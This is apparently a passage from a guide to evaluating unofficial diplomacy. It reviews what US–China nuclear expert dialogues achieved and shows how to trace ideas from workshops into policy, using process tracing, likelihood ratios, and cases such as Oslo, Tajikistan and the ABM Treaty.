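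The same approach works for asking about silence. Participants are more likely to describe a particular occasion when asked "Was there a time when you could have corrected someone about B and decided not to?" than when asked "Do you feel free to share what you learned?", which encourages them to just say yes. Asking for the date, the setting and who else was present makes it possible to check the account, which matters even more when interviews are part of the evidence that an idea influenced policy.

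Colleagues can help check a participant's claims. Rouhana notes that participants can suggest other people to interview, though they will tend to suggest those who agree with them. The evaluator should also choose some colleagues independently, such as others who were at the meeting where the participant says she spoke up. To protect her, the interviewer can ask what was said there about B without revealing that she attended a workshop. In some countries even that question could put her at risk, and the evaluator should then not ask it and should report her claim as unconfirmed.

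Colleagues also provide a comparison. Suppose three of the 12 participants can explain B's fear of a first strike before the workshop, and nine can six months after it. If the number of colleagues who can do so rises from three to seven over the same period, perhaps because B published a policy paper, much of the participants' improvement may have happened without the workshop.

The evaluator should look just as hard for cases in which nothing changed. This includes interviewing participants who seemed bored, following up with those who don't reply, and asking everyone whether any insight from the workshop later turned out to be wrong. The evaluator should also report how many people could not recall ever using what they heard. Readers need to know the size of the group too, because three good stories are much better evidence from a group of six than from a group of 56.

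## What US–China nuclear dialogues changed

American and Chinese experts have discussed nuclear weapons unofficially since the late 1980s. These discussions are the closest long-running precedent for expert talks between the two countries on other dangerous technologies. Some of the people involved have reviewed what the talks achieved, but none of them cites a record of what participants believed before the first meeting, so they had to reconstruct any change from memory, notes and old meeting reports.

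### Who ran the meetings

The main dialogue alternated between Beijing, where it met 11 times between 2004 and 2017, and Hawaii, where it met 11 times between 2005 and 2019. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, paid for almost all of it. In *Taking Stock*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants, Roberts (2020) puts the agency's spending at about $5 million, or roughly $230,000 per meeting.

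The Beijing meetings grew from 29 people in 2004 to more than 80. They brought together academics, retired generals and ambassadors, weapons scientists, and serving officials, which made them a Track 1.5 dialogue. Officers from the force that operates China's nuclear missiles began attending in the late 2000s. At first they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke, but later they presented papers.

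American and Chinese institutes organised the meetings jointly, without a neutral facilitator. The main organisers were the Pacific Forum in Honolulu and a Chinese foundation set up by former military officers. In the published agenda for one Beijing meeting, an American and a Chinese expert each presented on the session's topic (Pacific Forum, 2013). American officials advised the organisers beforehand on timing, content and the messages they wanted conveyed, and Chinese participants said they held their own coordination sessions.

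The organisers did some of a facilitator's work, such as setting the agenda and reminding participants that they were speaking for themselves. So this dialogue, like the Dartmouth Conference, can't show what a neutral facilitator would have added.

The reviews contain some hints about format. Participants seem to have talked more openly in Hawaii than in Beijing, but the Hawaii participants were less senior and a larger share were academics, so the setting may not be the reason. Small groups and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out an imaginary crisis, also helped Chinese participants speak more freely. The two sides agreed that they would have more latitude if an exercise involved fictitious countries, or India and Pakistan. But the organisers introduced these methods after participants had known each other for several years, so familiarity might explain much of the improvement.

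### What participants say they learned

Four reviews cover the dialogue. Wheeler's *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (2014) used meeting reports, emails from American participants and published writings to assess what the United States could learn from such talks. Roberts used project reports and his own notes, and also convened about a dozen experts from each country for a two-day online discussion in September 2020. Santoro and Gromoll's *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020) relied mainly on the meeting reports, several of which Santoro had written, and on the two authors' own experience and conversations. Santoro's *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022) drew mainly on the same meetings.

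| Review | What participants learned | What stayed fixed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler | What worried the other side, and something of China's internal debates | Chinese secrecy about forces and plans, and most Chinese complaints about US policy | Gains in knowledge were "modest and slow", but the talks were worth continuing |
| Roberts | The reasoning behind each country's nuclear strategy | Missile defence, US protection of allies, arms control | Roberts calls it a success; another contributor, Lewis Dunn, says it did too little to stop relations getting worse |
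| Santoro and Gromoll | What the other side meant by basic terms, and more about Chinese thinking and forces | Transparency, missile defence, whether to start official talks | Mixed success |
| Santoro | Where each country stood on the main issues | The meaning of some key terms, and China's refusal of official talks | Useful to both sides, but nobody can know the real impact |

The most convincing claims of learning are specific. American officials had often assured China that their missile defences could not stop a large attack. Roberts reports that Chinese experts found this irrelevant, because China planned no large attack. China had promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so its worry, like country B's in the earlier example, was that even a limited defence might stop the few missiles left after an American strike.

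Wheeler gives an even narrower example, in which Chinese participants presented several papers on what American ship-based interceptor missiles could do near the US mainland. Most of the Americans had never considered this a Chinese concern, because the United States does not normally expect to station those ships there.

In another session, Chinese participants suggested that destroying American satellites early in a conflict would calm it, because US forces depend on satellites and would have to back off. The Americans replied that such an attack would be highly escalatory and might lead to a nuclear response. Santoro and Gromoll write that the Chinese seemed incredulous. The Americans had learned of a dangerous belief on the other side, and the Chinese had heard that it might be wrong. It is unclear whether any of the Chinese participants stopped believing it, but both sides began to take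 the subject more seriously.

The Chinese also learned about American politics. They had long wanted Washington to state that it accepted "mutual vulnerability", meaning that each country could retaliate against the other and neither would try to escape this. Senior Americans told them that mutual vulnerability already existed, but that no president could say so to Congress, the public, or allies such as Japan that rely on American protection. Roberts thinks the Chinese came to understand these constraints, but they kept asking for the statement.

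Thomas, in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, introduces the views of a Chinese scholar who took part in the 2020 review. Chinese scholars understood why the United States would not say that it accepted China's ability to retaliate, but they still worried that its refusal might mean it was considering a pre-emptive strike.

More information did not always help either. The Chinese government turned down an official technical briefing on THAAD, an American missile defence system intended for South Korea, but Chinese participants in the dialogue received one. Their detailed questions suggested they had studied the system closely, yet they still thought it threatened China's ability to retaliate. Explaining the system's current purpose could not resolve this concern because, they said, China's military leaders judge a system by what it could do rather than what its owner intends,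 since intentions can change quickly.

### The argument over "strategic stability"

The two sides' uses of "strategic stability" show how people can understand each other better without agreeing. American experts generally used the term narrowly, to mean that neither side has good reason to use nuclear weapons in a crisis or to start an arms race. Chinese experts applied it to the whole relationship, including whether the United States would make room for a more powerful China. When an American proposed to preserve strategic stability, she might have meant only that nobody should be tempted to launch missiles, while her Chinese counterpart might have heard a plan to stop China's rise.

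"Deterrence" caused similar trouble, because Chinese experts associated the word with blackmail. Santoro and Gromoll recall that the Chinese experts looked alarmed when Americans spoke of strengthening it. The two sides took four or five years to reach a common understanding of such basic terms.

A separate dialogue tackled the problem by producing a bilingual glossary. A committee of the US National Academies had been meeting a group of Chinese scientists since 1988, and they started work on the glossary in 2006. Each side formed a working group, and the two groups exchanged drafts by email, met three times, and sent a draft to outside experts in both countries. The resulting *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (National Research Council, 2008) contains about 1,000 terms.

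According to Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009), one of the hardest terms was "assassin's mace", a Chinese expression for a weapon that lets a weaker side surprise a stronger one. Gregory Kulacki, who organised nuclear talks with Chinese experts for the Union of Concerned Scientists, said at a Carnegie Endowment (2011) event that the two sides had failed to agree on several key concepts, and compared their discussions to chickens talking with ducks. Wheeler adds that discussing the definitions was useful because a sentence or so could not do justice to ideas like deterrence.

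Some evidence suggests that the glossary mattered to governments. China later led an official glossary project with the United States, Russia, Britain and France, and the five countries presented the result in 2015. The National Academies say that their earlier glossary led to this project. Chinese participants independently supported that claim, telling Americans that the experience had made China willing to take the lead. Wheeler could not establish how much anyone in China used the original glossary or whether it had corrected any misunderstandings.

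Later in the main dialogue, Chinese participants became more receptive to the American meaning of strategic stability, just as the Trump administration was dropping the term. In his essay for the 2020 collection, the Chinese physicist and arms control scholar Li Bin defined it almost exactly as the Americans had, as a situation with no incentive to use nuclear weapons or engage in an arms race. He then proposed that the United States promise not to undermine China's ability to retaliate, and that China promise in return not to try to match the size of the American arsenal. Washington had avoided making its side of that promise for years. Li and the Americans could now agree on the definition and still disagree about what stability required of each government.

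It is less clear that the dialogue produced this change. Li had held a fellowship at MIT and Princeton long before. Li and Nie were already analysing strategic stability between the two countries for Chinese readers in an article published in China in 2008, which appeared in English as *Translation* (Li and Nie, 2009). Some Chinese experts would probably have adopted the term from American books and universities anyway. An outside panel would have shown how much the meetings added.

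An evaluator could also have tested participants' understanding of "deterrence" directly. Before the first meeting and again after five years, each participant could have written down how an expert from the other country would interpret the sentence "We want to strengthen deterrence in Asia." An American who wrote "as reassurance" in 2004 and "as a threat to coerce China" in 2009 would have learned how Chinese experts interpreted the term, whether or not she agreed with them.

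### Telling learning from talking points

Much of what participants said in these meetings was their government's official position. Wheeler describes a standard set of Chinese complaints about missile defence, arms sales to Taiwan and American double standards, which American organisers called "boilerplate". Americans would then correct or qualify these complaints. Santoro and Gromoll say the exchanges about Taiwan became a ritual in which each side stated its position and moved on. Most participants had probably heard these arguments before, even though a transcript would show the two delegations responding to each other.

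Americans delivered messages too, and Roberts lists reinforcing US messages on deterrence among the dialogue's achievements. That was a legitimate purpose for the Pentagon, but it is different from learning, and an evaluator can't tell from how well a message was delivered whether the listener understood it.

People can learn from official positions the first time they hear them explained, but after many repetitions they learn more from remarks that depart from them. In a sign of openness, Chinese participants began to disagree with each other in front of the Americans, for instance on whether China would keep its promise never to use nuclear weapons first if conventional weapons were destroying its nuclear forces. In 2016, they reported that the military had orders to work out how far the American and Russian arsenals would have to shrink before China joined arms control, instead of repeating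 that it would join "when conditions are ripe".

Wheeler thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to know how far open disagreements among the Chinese participants reflected the real debate in Beijing. A delegation could also stage a disagreement to make a hard line look like a compromise. Wheeler noticed that the Chinese had become less persistent in criticising Washington's refusal to rule out using nuclear weapons first. They may have accepted the American explanation that refusing to rule out first use is not the same as planning it, or they may have got tired of asking. Santoro and Gromoll found that most of the Chinese understood the distinction but that some continued to reject it.

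An evaluator could count how many of the Chinese statements in a meeting's notes had already appeared in government documents. If 44 of 50 statements about missile defence had appeared in documents from the previous two years, the other six would be the best places to look for something that Americans could not have learned by reading. The evaluator would need notes from both sides, because the American organisers who wrote the existing reports recorded what interested them.

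What the Chinese experts learned is harder to count. Santoro and Gromoll acknowledge that most of the information Americans provided was already public. Chinese experts could have read the main US policy documents at home, so they benefited mostly from hearing Americans explain them and answer questions.

Testing predictions would provide stronger evidence than counting or recollection. Before South Korea agreed to host THAAD in 2016, an evaluator could have asked American participants, and similar experts who had never attended, how China would respond. Chinese participants had already complained about the system, and Beijing later punished South Korea for accepting it. If the American participants had predicted the punishment more often than the other experts, that would have been good evidence that the dialogue taught them something useful.

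### How far to trust the reviewers

Most of the people who reviewed the dialogue had run or attended it, so they had the same reasons to overestimate it that organisers have with their own workshops. Roberts took part in most of the meetings and briefly helped to organise them. Gromoll attended many, and Santoro was both an organiser and a participant. Wheeler's employer, the Institute for Defense Analyses, had helped to organise early meetings in Beijing. The agency that funded the dialogue also funded their review.

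The reviewers also had no fixed standard for judging the dialogue, so whether it counts as a success depends on the standard used. Roberts writes that the organisers began without clearly defined objectives, beyond a general wish for the two countries to "demystify" themselves to each other, yet he concludes that the dialogue exceeded expectations. Santoro and Gromoll say that the main American objective was to prepare for official talks, which did not follow while the dialogue lasted.

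American and Chinese participants gave similar accounts of the benefits in 2020, which is somewhat reassuring because they had different reasons to exaggerate. But they had read each other's papers and revised their own after talking, so their accounts were not independent. The group also consisted of core participants, so it probably didn't include anyone who had decided years earlier that the meetings were a waste of time.

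The accounts differ in ways that raise doubts about how well the two sides understood each other. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, remembers an early understanding that nuclear weapons would play little or no role in a war over Taiwan. Roberts remembers that Chinese experts were reluctant to discuss whether they might, and that many Americans concluded the Chinese found the subject uninteresting. If both memories are accurate, the Chinese side believed the two had reached an understanding on a question that the American side thought they had not managed to discuss.

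The two sides disagree about who refused official talks. American reviewers say China declined invitations for years. An article on China-US Focus says that when the Trump administration demanded that China join its arms control negotiations with Russia, China offered to consider bilateral talks with the United States and received no positive response. Both accounts could be true of different years, but each side's experts seem to remember mainly the other side's refusals.

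Still, the reviewers criticized the dialogues as well as promoting them. Santoro and Gromoll call the results mixed, and Santoro later wrote that there had been little problem-solving except at some tabletop exercises. Dunn complains that participants kept returning to the same grievances instead of building on earlier meetings. These admissions deserve more weight than the praise, as with the practitioners interviewed after Oslo.

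The funding agency paid for the meetings for 15 years, which suggests that it found them useful. It stopped in 2019, partly because each meeting seemed to yield fewer new insights. But it also wanted to punish China for refusing official talks, and the Chinese side had failed to host a Beijing meeting in 2018 or 2019 and was sending less senior people. Yao blames the worsening political climate, including American sanctions, visa problems and the harassment of Chinese participants at US airports.

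### What China's build-up does and doesn't prove

Chinese participants repeatedly said that China would not race to match the American arsenal. In 2021, evidence emerged that China was building more than 100 new missile silos. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads and projects 1,000 by 2030. A sceptic might conclude that the Chinese experts had misled the Americans, or that nobody had learned anything from 15 years of talks.

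China's missile build-up does not show how much its experts learned from the dialogues, because the experts did not decide how many missiles China built. Roberts reports that the Communist Party rejected their apparently unanimous advice to accept official talks, and one participant complained that Beijing "was not listening to us". Leaders who rejected that advice could also have ignored their experts on the size of the arsenal.

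The Chinese had also warned that they might expand their nuclear force. They said many times that China, unlike the Soviet Union, could afford an arms race, and that the size of their force depended on American missile defences and conventional weapons. An American who remembered that condition would have been less surprised by the new silos than one who remembered only the promise not to seek equal numbers.

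Americans understood the thinking of Chinese experts best, but the build-up showed that this thinking was an incomplete guide to what China would do. Roberts admitted in 2020 that the dialogue had not settled the American debate about the future of China's nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China* argues that Chinese nuclear policy thinking lacks clarity and consistency. If so, there may have been no settled plan for the experts to explain or for skilled facilitation to uncover.

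The organisers can fairly reply to their critics that the two governments had almost no official talks about nuclear weapons for most of this period, so an imperfect dialogue was usually the only one available. Because China published very little about its forces, even a few candid remarks were valuable to the Americans. At $230,000 a meeting, the dialogue did not have to achieve much to be worth the money. Its Chinese participants argued in 2020 that the Americans' wish for official talks had hindered a process that was already benefiting both sides.

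This is a persuasive argument for holding the meetings. The examples of ship-based interceptors and attacks on satellites are too specific to be mere politeness, and the Americans probably would not have heard them so early elsewhere. The argument is weaker as a defence of how the organisers ran the meetings, because a dialogue can be better than none and still waste half its time on speeches that everyone has heard. Santoro recommends that the co-chairs keep tight control of future discussions and push participants to solve problems, which is much of what a facilitator would do.

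The dialogue may also have gradually built up Chinese expertise. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2011, Li Bin described how China's nuclear scientists had gained expertise through international dialogues, which gave their leaders the confidence to encourage more dialogues. Roberts found that in 2004 Chinese experts knew little about the issues and vocabulary of the nuclear relationship with the United States. By 2020 there were many more of these experts, and they were better prepared. A questionnaire given to the same people before and after each meeting would not detect this effect, because many of the people who benefited were students when the talks began. But China's universities and armed forces were also growing quickly, so the dialogue can explain only part of the improvement.

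### Talks in 2025 and 2026

The two governments eventually held official nuclear talks in November 2023. FCNL (2023), a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, welcomed them as a rare break in the tension. Unofficial meetings have continued since, still with hosts from both countries.

In July 2025, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a Harvard research project and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences held a five-day Track 2 dialogue. Peach, a fellow at the American Academy, reports that Chinese participants were worried about Golden Dome, a proposed American missile defence system that would put interceptors in space. The Americans acknowledged that it could be destabilising but said it would be expensive and was unlikely to be working before President Trump left office. The exchange was much like those about missile defence in 2010.

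One Chinese statement was more informative. Chinese participants explained that their country's existing arsenal now seemed too small for minimum deterrence, the policy of keeping only enough weapons to deter an attack. Earlier participants had cited the same policy to explain why the arsenal was small. An American who heard both explanations would have learned that the policy could stay the same while the number of weapons it required went up. The later explanation may well be the new official line, but it would still help her predict what China does next.

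Peach writes that participants agreed on the need for more communication and suggested measures such as having the two countries notify each other of missile launches. The American delegation later briefed State Department officials. She doesn't say how many participants already held these views when they arrived.

The most recent meeting dealt with an easier subject, nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear materials and facilities from theft and attack. NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts together near Beijing on 28 and 29 July 2026 (NTI, 2026). Topics included using AI to detect intruders and securing new types of reactor. Each delegation presented its analysis, and the participants then identified common goals and next steps. Santoro and Gromoll had found that the two countries differed much less on nuclear security than on other nuclear questions, so the participants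 may already have agreed before the meeting.

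## Tracing ideas into official policy

After the July 2025 dialogue, the American delegation told State Department officials what the experts had discussed. That doesn't show whether anyone in government used those ideas.

Finding out which of these happened is harder than measuring what participants learned, because the evaluator has to trace an idea through offices that keep their papers secret. The people in those offices may also have heard the same idea from someone else.

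### How ideas leave the room

Çuhadar and Paffenholz (2020), in *Transfer 2.0*, distinguish upward transfer, which reaches official negotiations, from downward transfer, which reaches public opinion. Upward transfer is most direct when a participant takes a government job or joins a negotiating team. She brings unwritten knowledge, such as which of the other side's experts its minister listens to, so her influence leaves few traces.

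Participants and organisers can also brief officials, or go through an official mediator. Paffenholz and Hashem (2022), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, interviewed someone whose organisation ran unofficial meetings on the war in Yemen. The United Nations (UN) envoy's office sent an observer to every meeting held abroad and always received a report. A mediator is especially useful when the two sides aren't speaking, because the mediator can put an idea to both without revealing who suggested it.

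Ideas that reach policy through documents are the easiest to trace. Carstarphen and Shapiro's *USIP Report on Dialogue Projects and Transfer* (2016) reviewed 105 USIP-funded dialogue projects and found that 74% distributed a product, such as research findings, training materials or a film. In 44% of the projects, people lobbied leaders to change policy.

Ideas reach policy more slowly through public debate. Participants write articles and give interviews, and an official may eventually pick up an idea without knowing where it came from. Rouhana thought workshop participants had an advantage in public debate because they could say from experience that people on the other side would accept a proposal.

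Governments also introduce ideas into dialogues. *Bridging Divides*, a Princeton University report on unofficial diplomacy in the Middle East (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013), points out that officials can ask trusted participants to float a proposal and report how the other side reacts. If that proposal later becomes policy, the dialogue's notes may be the oldest available record of it, even though the proposal came from a ministry.

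### Following one idea step by step

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about a single case by asking what evidence each rival explanation predicts. For an idea from a dialogue, it has five steps:

1. Write the idea down as specifically as possible and date its first appearance in the dialogue.
2. Look for earlier sources, including the governments themselves.
3. Identify who could have carried it to officials.
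4. Find out when it entered the official record, and in whose draft.
5. List the rival explanations and look for evidence that one predicts and the others don't.

Allen and colleagues argue that ideas developed during more than ten years of unofficial US–Iranian dialogue laid the groundwork for the November 2013 interim agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. To support this, they compare the agreement with proposals that people involved in the dialogues had published in March 2008, April 2013 and August 2013.

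The April 2013 proposal is specific enough to trace. Under it, Iran would stop producing uranium enriched to 20% and enrich no higher than 3.5% to 5%. Seven months later, Iran agreed to stop enriching above 5%.

The second step of the claim is doubtful. In May 2012, the six powers negotiating with Iran asked it to stop enriching uranium to 20%, so the April 2013 proposal can't have been the source of that demand. The most distinctive idea in the 2008 proposal was that Iran would work on nuclear fuel only under a multilateral arrangement, but Allen and colleagues don't list this among the terms of the interim agreement. Ideas are hardest to trace to a single dialogue when many people promote them at once, as with the 2024 US–China pledge that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

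The case is stronger that participants carried ideas from the unofficial discussions into official policy. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, and Puneet Talwar of the White House staff had both taken part in those discussions, and Talwar later played an important role in both the official talks and a secret channel. But Zarif could also have learned American positions while he was Iran's ambassador to the UN.

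For the fourth step, an evaluator would need the negotiators' drafts, which governments usually keep secret for decades. Until they are released, the best substitute is to interview several participants in the negotiations separately about who first wrote a particular clause.

The main rival explanations are economic sanctions and the election of a new Iranian president in June 2013. If these factors were enough, the drafts should contain compromises between positions the governments already held. If the dialogue supplied ideas, at least one draft should contain an idea that participants had proposed but neither government had put forward. The published texts fit the first prediction better. The dialogue may still have helped Zarif and Talwar judge what the other side would accept, but comparing the texts could not show that.

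### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Some evidence should change an evaluator's mind much more than other evidence. A rule from probability theory makes this precise:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the evaluator's odds before she sees the evidence, and the posterior odds are her odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of finding it if the claim is false.

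Suppose participants in a workshop propose that country A give country B 36 hours' notice of missile tests, and A starts giving notice a year later. An evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that A's ministry got the idea from the workshop. The table shows how each of four findings, taken alone, would change that estimate. The probabilities are invented.

| Finding | Chance if the idea came from the workshop | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
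|---|---|---|---|---|
| A participant later joined the ministry | 45% | 40% | 1.1 | 22% |
| A participant says the ministry used the workshop's idea | 80% | 40% | 2 | 33% |
| A ministry memo repeats the workshop's odd figure of 36 hours | 30% | 1% | 30 | 88% |
| A search of the ministry's files finds no such memo | 70% | 99% | 0.7 | 15% |

The participant's new job proves little because organisers invite people who are likely to get such jobs. Evidence that is about equally likely under every explanation has a likelihood ratio close to one, even if it looks impressive in a report to funders. The memo is stronger evidence because hardly anyone would arrive at 36 hours independently.

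The last two rows also show that failing to find strong evidence can be a weak objection, because most ideas that reach a ministry never appear in a memo that names their source. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls evidence like the memo a "smoking gun". He contrasts it with a "hoop test", which a claim must pass to survive, though passing proves little. For example, the claim that a ministry got an idea from a workshop fails if the ministry's draft predates the workshop's discussion of it.

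An evaluator may multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose three participants each say that the ministry used their idea, and each account has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the accounts are independent, together they raise the probability from 20% to 67%. But if the participants have been telling each other the story at reunions for ten years, their agreement is little stronger evidence than one person's account, and the probability should be closer to 33%.

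People will disagree about the numbers, particularly the prior. A sceptic who started at 2% would be at 38% after seeing the memo, while someone who started at 50% would be at 97%. Writing the numbers down at least shows whether two evaluators disagree about the evidence or started with different priors.

### Kelman's workshops and the Oslo accords

Kelman claimed that his workshops had contributed to the 1993 Oslo accords in three ways. As Rouhana quotes him, they had developed cadres prepared to negotiate productively, produced information and ideas that fed into the negotiations, and fostered a political atmosphere in which the two sides were open to a new relationship. Rouhana found no clear empirical evidence for these claims.

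The best-supported claim is that workshop participants went on to take part in official negotiations. Four of the six Palestinians in Kelman's continuing workshop joined the official negotiating team in 1991. But that team did not negotiate the Oslo accords. Çuhadar and Dayton recount that the Oslo process began as separate, unofficial, Norwegian-sponsored meetings between Israeli academics and people affiliated with the PLO. The Palestinian negotiators at the public talks in Washington were mostly unaware of it. Kelman's participants could still have influenced PLO leaders in other ways, but their membership in the official team doesn't show that they did.

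The claim that ideas from the workshops reached the accords is weaker. The accords provided for a transitional period of up to five years in which Palestinians would govern some of their own affairs. Israel, Egypt and the United States had agreed on a similar five-year transition at Camp David in 1978, so the negotiators had an official source for it. Other ideas might have come from the workshops, but Kelman allowed no recordings, which makes it difficult to show what participants proposed and when.

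A change in atmosphere is the hardest of the three to test, but Rouhana took it seriously despite his scepticism. Left-wing Israelis had been meeting PLO representatives for years, but he thought such contact became more legitimate when mainstream figures, including a former ambassador and a future cabinet minister, joined his and Kelman's high-level group.

He also suggested that hundreds of meetings run by many organisers might have built enough support among the two elites to tip the balance towards negotiation, in which case Kelman's workshops would deserve only part of the credit. He saw no evidence that the meetings had pushed Israel's government into talks, though they could have made talks easier once it had strategic reasons to hold them.

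Other writers have repeated the claim without adding much evidence. Saunders guessed that two decades of unofficial contact deserved a significant share of the credit for the handshake between Yitzhak Rabin and Yasser Arafat in 1993, but admitted he had no proof. Allen and colleagues write that observers widely credit Kelman with laying the groundwork for the Oslo accords, which they misdate to 1994. People will repeat a respected scholar's claim whether or not it is true, so the claim's popularity is almost no evidence that it is true.

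The Norwegian channel is much better evidence that unofficial talks can produce an agreement, since the talks became official and their text became the accord. However, Saunders considered it almost unique because the authorities on both sides eventually adopted the group's work.

### Four initiatives on water and Jerusalem

Comparing several dialogues can show whether a pattern holds beyond one famous case. *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar, 2009) compares four unofficial Israeli–Palestinian initiatives, each about either water or Jerusalem. Most relied on working with influential people, and they affected the process of negotiation more than its outcome.

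Effects on process include negotiators learning more about the subject or about how the other side thinks about it. An effect on the outcome would be, for example, a clause about sharing an aquifer that came from a workshop. Çuhadar found similar kinds of learning in the water and Jerusalem negotiations, which suggests that the effects on process were not limited to one subject.

However, some of the difference between effects on process and effects on outcomes may come from the evidence available. An evaluator can check a clause against earlier drafts and often find that somebody else wrote it first, but a negotiator's statement that a workshop helped him understand the other side is harder to disprove. If evaluators test outcomes more strictly than process, they will find fewer effects on outcomes even when both kinds of effect are equally common.

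In the one case where Çuhadar found successful transfer to an outcome, the organisers had carried out their transfer strategy effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political willingness. These conditions are useful to look for, but one success can't show whether all three are necessary. Evaluators who know that leaders reached an agreement may also infer from it that the leaders were willing. They can avoid this by asking people outside the dialogue to rate the leaders' willingness before the outcome is known.

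Transfer was also less effective when more people or ideas from the dialogue reached one side's negotiators than the other's. Suppose state A's delegation includes three former workshop participants and state B's includes none. A's negotiators may propose a compromise that everyone in the workshop liked, but B's negotiators, who have never heard of it, may suspect a trick. Organisers can reduce this risk by inviting people with similar access to their governments, and evaluators should trace each idea in both governments.

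### The Inter-Tajik Dialogue

The main evidence for the influence of sustained dialogue comes from the dialogue between factions in Tajikistan's civil war, which Saunders helped to run from 1993. According to Allen and colleagues, the participants agreed on principles for negotiation just before formal UN talks began in 1994. They also say that the dialogue helped to define the issues for negotiation, and that people involved in the UN talks could draw on relationships they had formed in the dialogue.

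Saunders goes further, writing that early in the war this kind of dialogue was the only way those involved could find to prepare for formal negotiations.

This is stronger evidence than Kelman had for Oslo. The dialogue produced a document on how to negotiate, its date is known, and negotiations followed almost at once. If the factions had few other ways to talk, they are also less likely to have got the same ideas from another meeting than Israelis and Palestinians, who had hundreds of meetings.

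Saunders and his colleague Randa Slim have also described a plausible mechanism. In January 1994, opposition participants brought a common platform to the dialogue, and participants close to the government questioned them about it at length. The questioners left believing there was now a basis for negotiation and promised to tell the government. About a month later, the government agreed to UN talks. If this account is accurate, these participants changed their view of whether the opposition was ready to negotiate and passed the new view on to the people who had to decide.

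But the government had other reasons to negotiate. UN envoys had been trying to arrange talks since 1993, and Russia, whose troops were helping to protect the government, also wanted a settlement. Because the dialogue and this outside pressure occurred over the same months, we can't separate their effects by timing. Minutes of the government's discussions might help us do so. They should mention the opposition's platform or what the participants reported about it if the dialogue mattered, and be mostly about Moscow if Russian pressure was decisive.

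The evidence also comes mainly from people who ran the dialogue. Allen and colleagues cite an article by Saunders for their account, so their account is not independent confirmation of his.

The case that the dialogue influenced official policy is weaker for the peace agreement of June 1997 than for the start of the talks. The dialogue's participants had been meeting for more than three years when the Taliban captured Kabul in September 1996. The prospect of a hostile Afghanistan next door alarmed Russia, Iran and many Tajiks on both sides, and it explains the timing of the final settlement better than the dialogue does. The dialogue may have affected the content of the settlement, but showing this would require tracing a specific clause back to it.

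### Missile defence before the ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Their scientists had discussed such defences for years at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, and in a smaller study group that the Harvard chemist Paul Doty organised. The Americans argued that missile defences would not work well and would encourage the other side to build more missiles.

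In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that these contacts helped to change Soviet policy. American scientists persuaded Soviet colleagues, some of whom had access to the leadership. Evangelista adds that the Soviet system gave outsiders few ways to reach its leaders, but that leaders who accepted an idea could act on it without winning over a parliament.

An evaluator can date the argument to January 1964, when the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and the engineer Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, presented a paper against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in India. The Soviet participants could plausibly have carried the argument to their government, since they included senior members of the Academy of Sciences.

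In June 1967, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, made much the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it, but in June 1968 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that the Soviet Union was ready to discuss limits on both offensive missiles and missile defences.

Soviet leaders could have heard the argument against missile defence from their own weapons scientists, even if no Soviet scientist had ever met an American. Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet nuclear weapons and was not a Pugwash participant, recalled in his memoirs that he and most of his colleagues had studied the question as part of their secret work. They had concluded that an opponent could defeat a missile defence for much less than it cost to build. In July 1967, a month after Glassboro, Sakharov wrote to the party leadership urging it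 to accept the American proposal.

A more sceptical explanation, which leaves out persuasion altogether, is that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid an arms race they expected to lose. The Soviet defence system around Moscow was expensive and had technical problems. The United States announced in September 1967 that it would build its own system, and Gromyko's announcement came three days after the US Senate voted to fund it. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth made a similar objection in *International Security* in the winter of 2000–01, arguing that scholars who credited new ideas with ending the Cold War had underestimated the Soviet Union's economic decline. They were writing about the 1980s, but the same reasoning applies here.

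However, the sceptical explanation is incomplete, because fear of American defences could just as easily have led Moscow to build more defences of its own or more missiles. To prefer a treaty that limited both sides' defences, Soviet leaders probably had to believe that defences were a poor investment or made an arms race worse, and somebody had to persuade them of that. The three-day interval is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a government rarely reverses a major policy in three days.

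The scientists' meetings probably contributed something, but Sakharov's letter makes it hard to say how much. The best test would be Soviet papers written between Glassboro and Gromyko's speech. Evangelista's case would be much stronger if officials repeated calculations from Pugwash papers, and weaker if they wrote mainly about costs and the American programme. Even if the Soviet papers strongly supported Evangelista, they would be little evidence about facilitation, because the scientists mostly ran these meetings themselves.

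### Yemen, Syria and the project review

The dialogues associated with Oslo, Tajikistan and the ABM Treaty are famous partly because agreements followed. A researcher who studied only such cases would overestimate how often dialogues influence policy, because the sample would leave out those that led to no agreement.

Paffenholz and Hashem studied the wars in Yemen and Syria, where official talks had stalled. They drew on 31 interviewees and 25 workshop participants, all of whom had taken part in, organised or funded peace efforts there. Most attempts at transfer had failed. Even the people who described successes often did so vaguely, or doubted that the success had made any difference.

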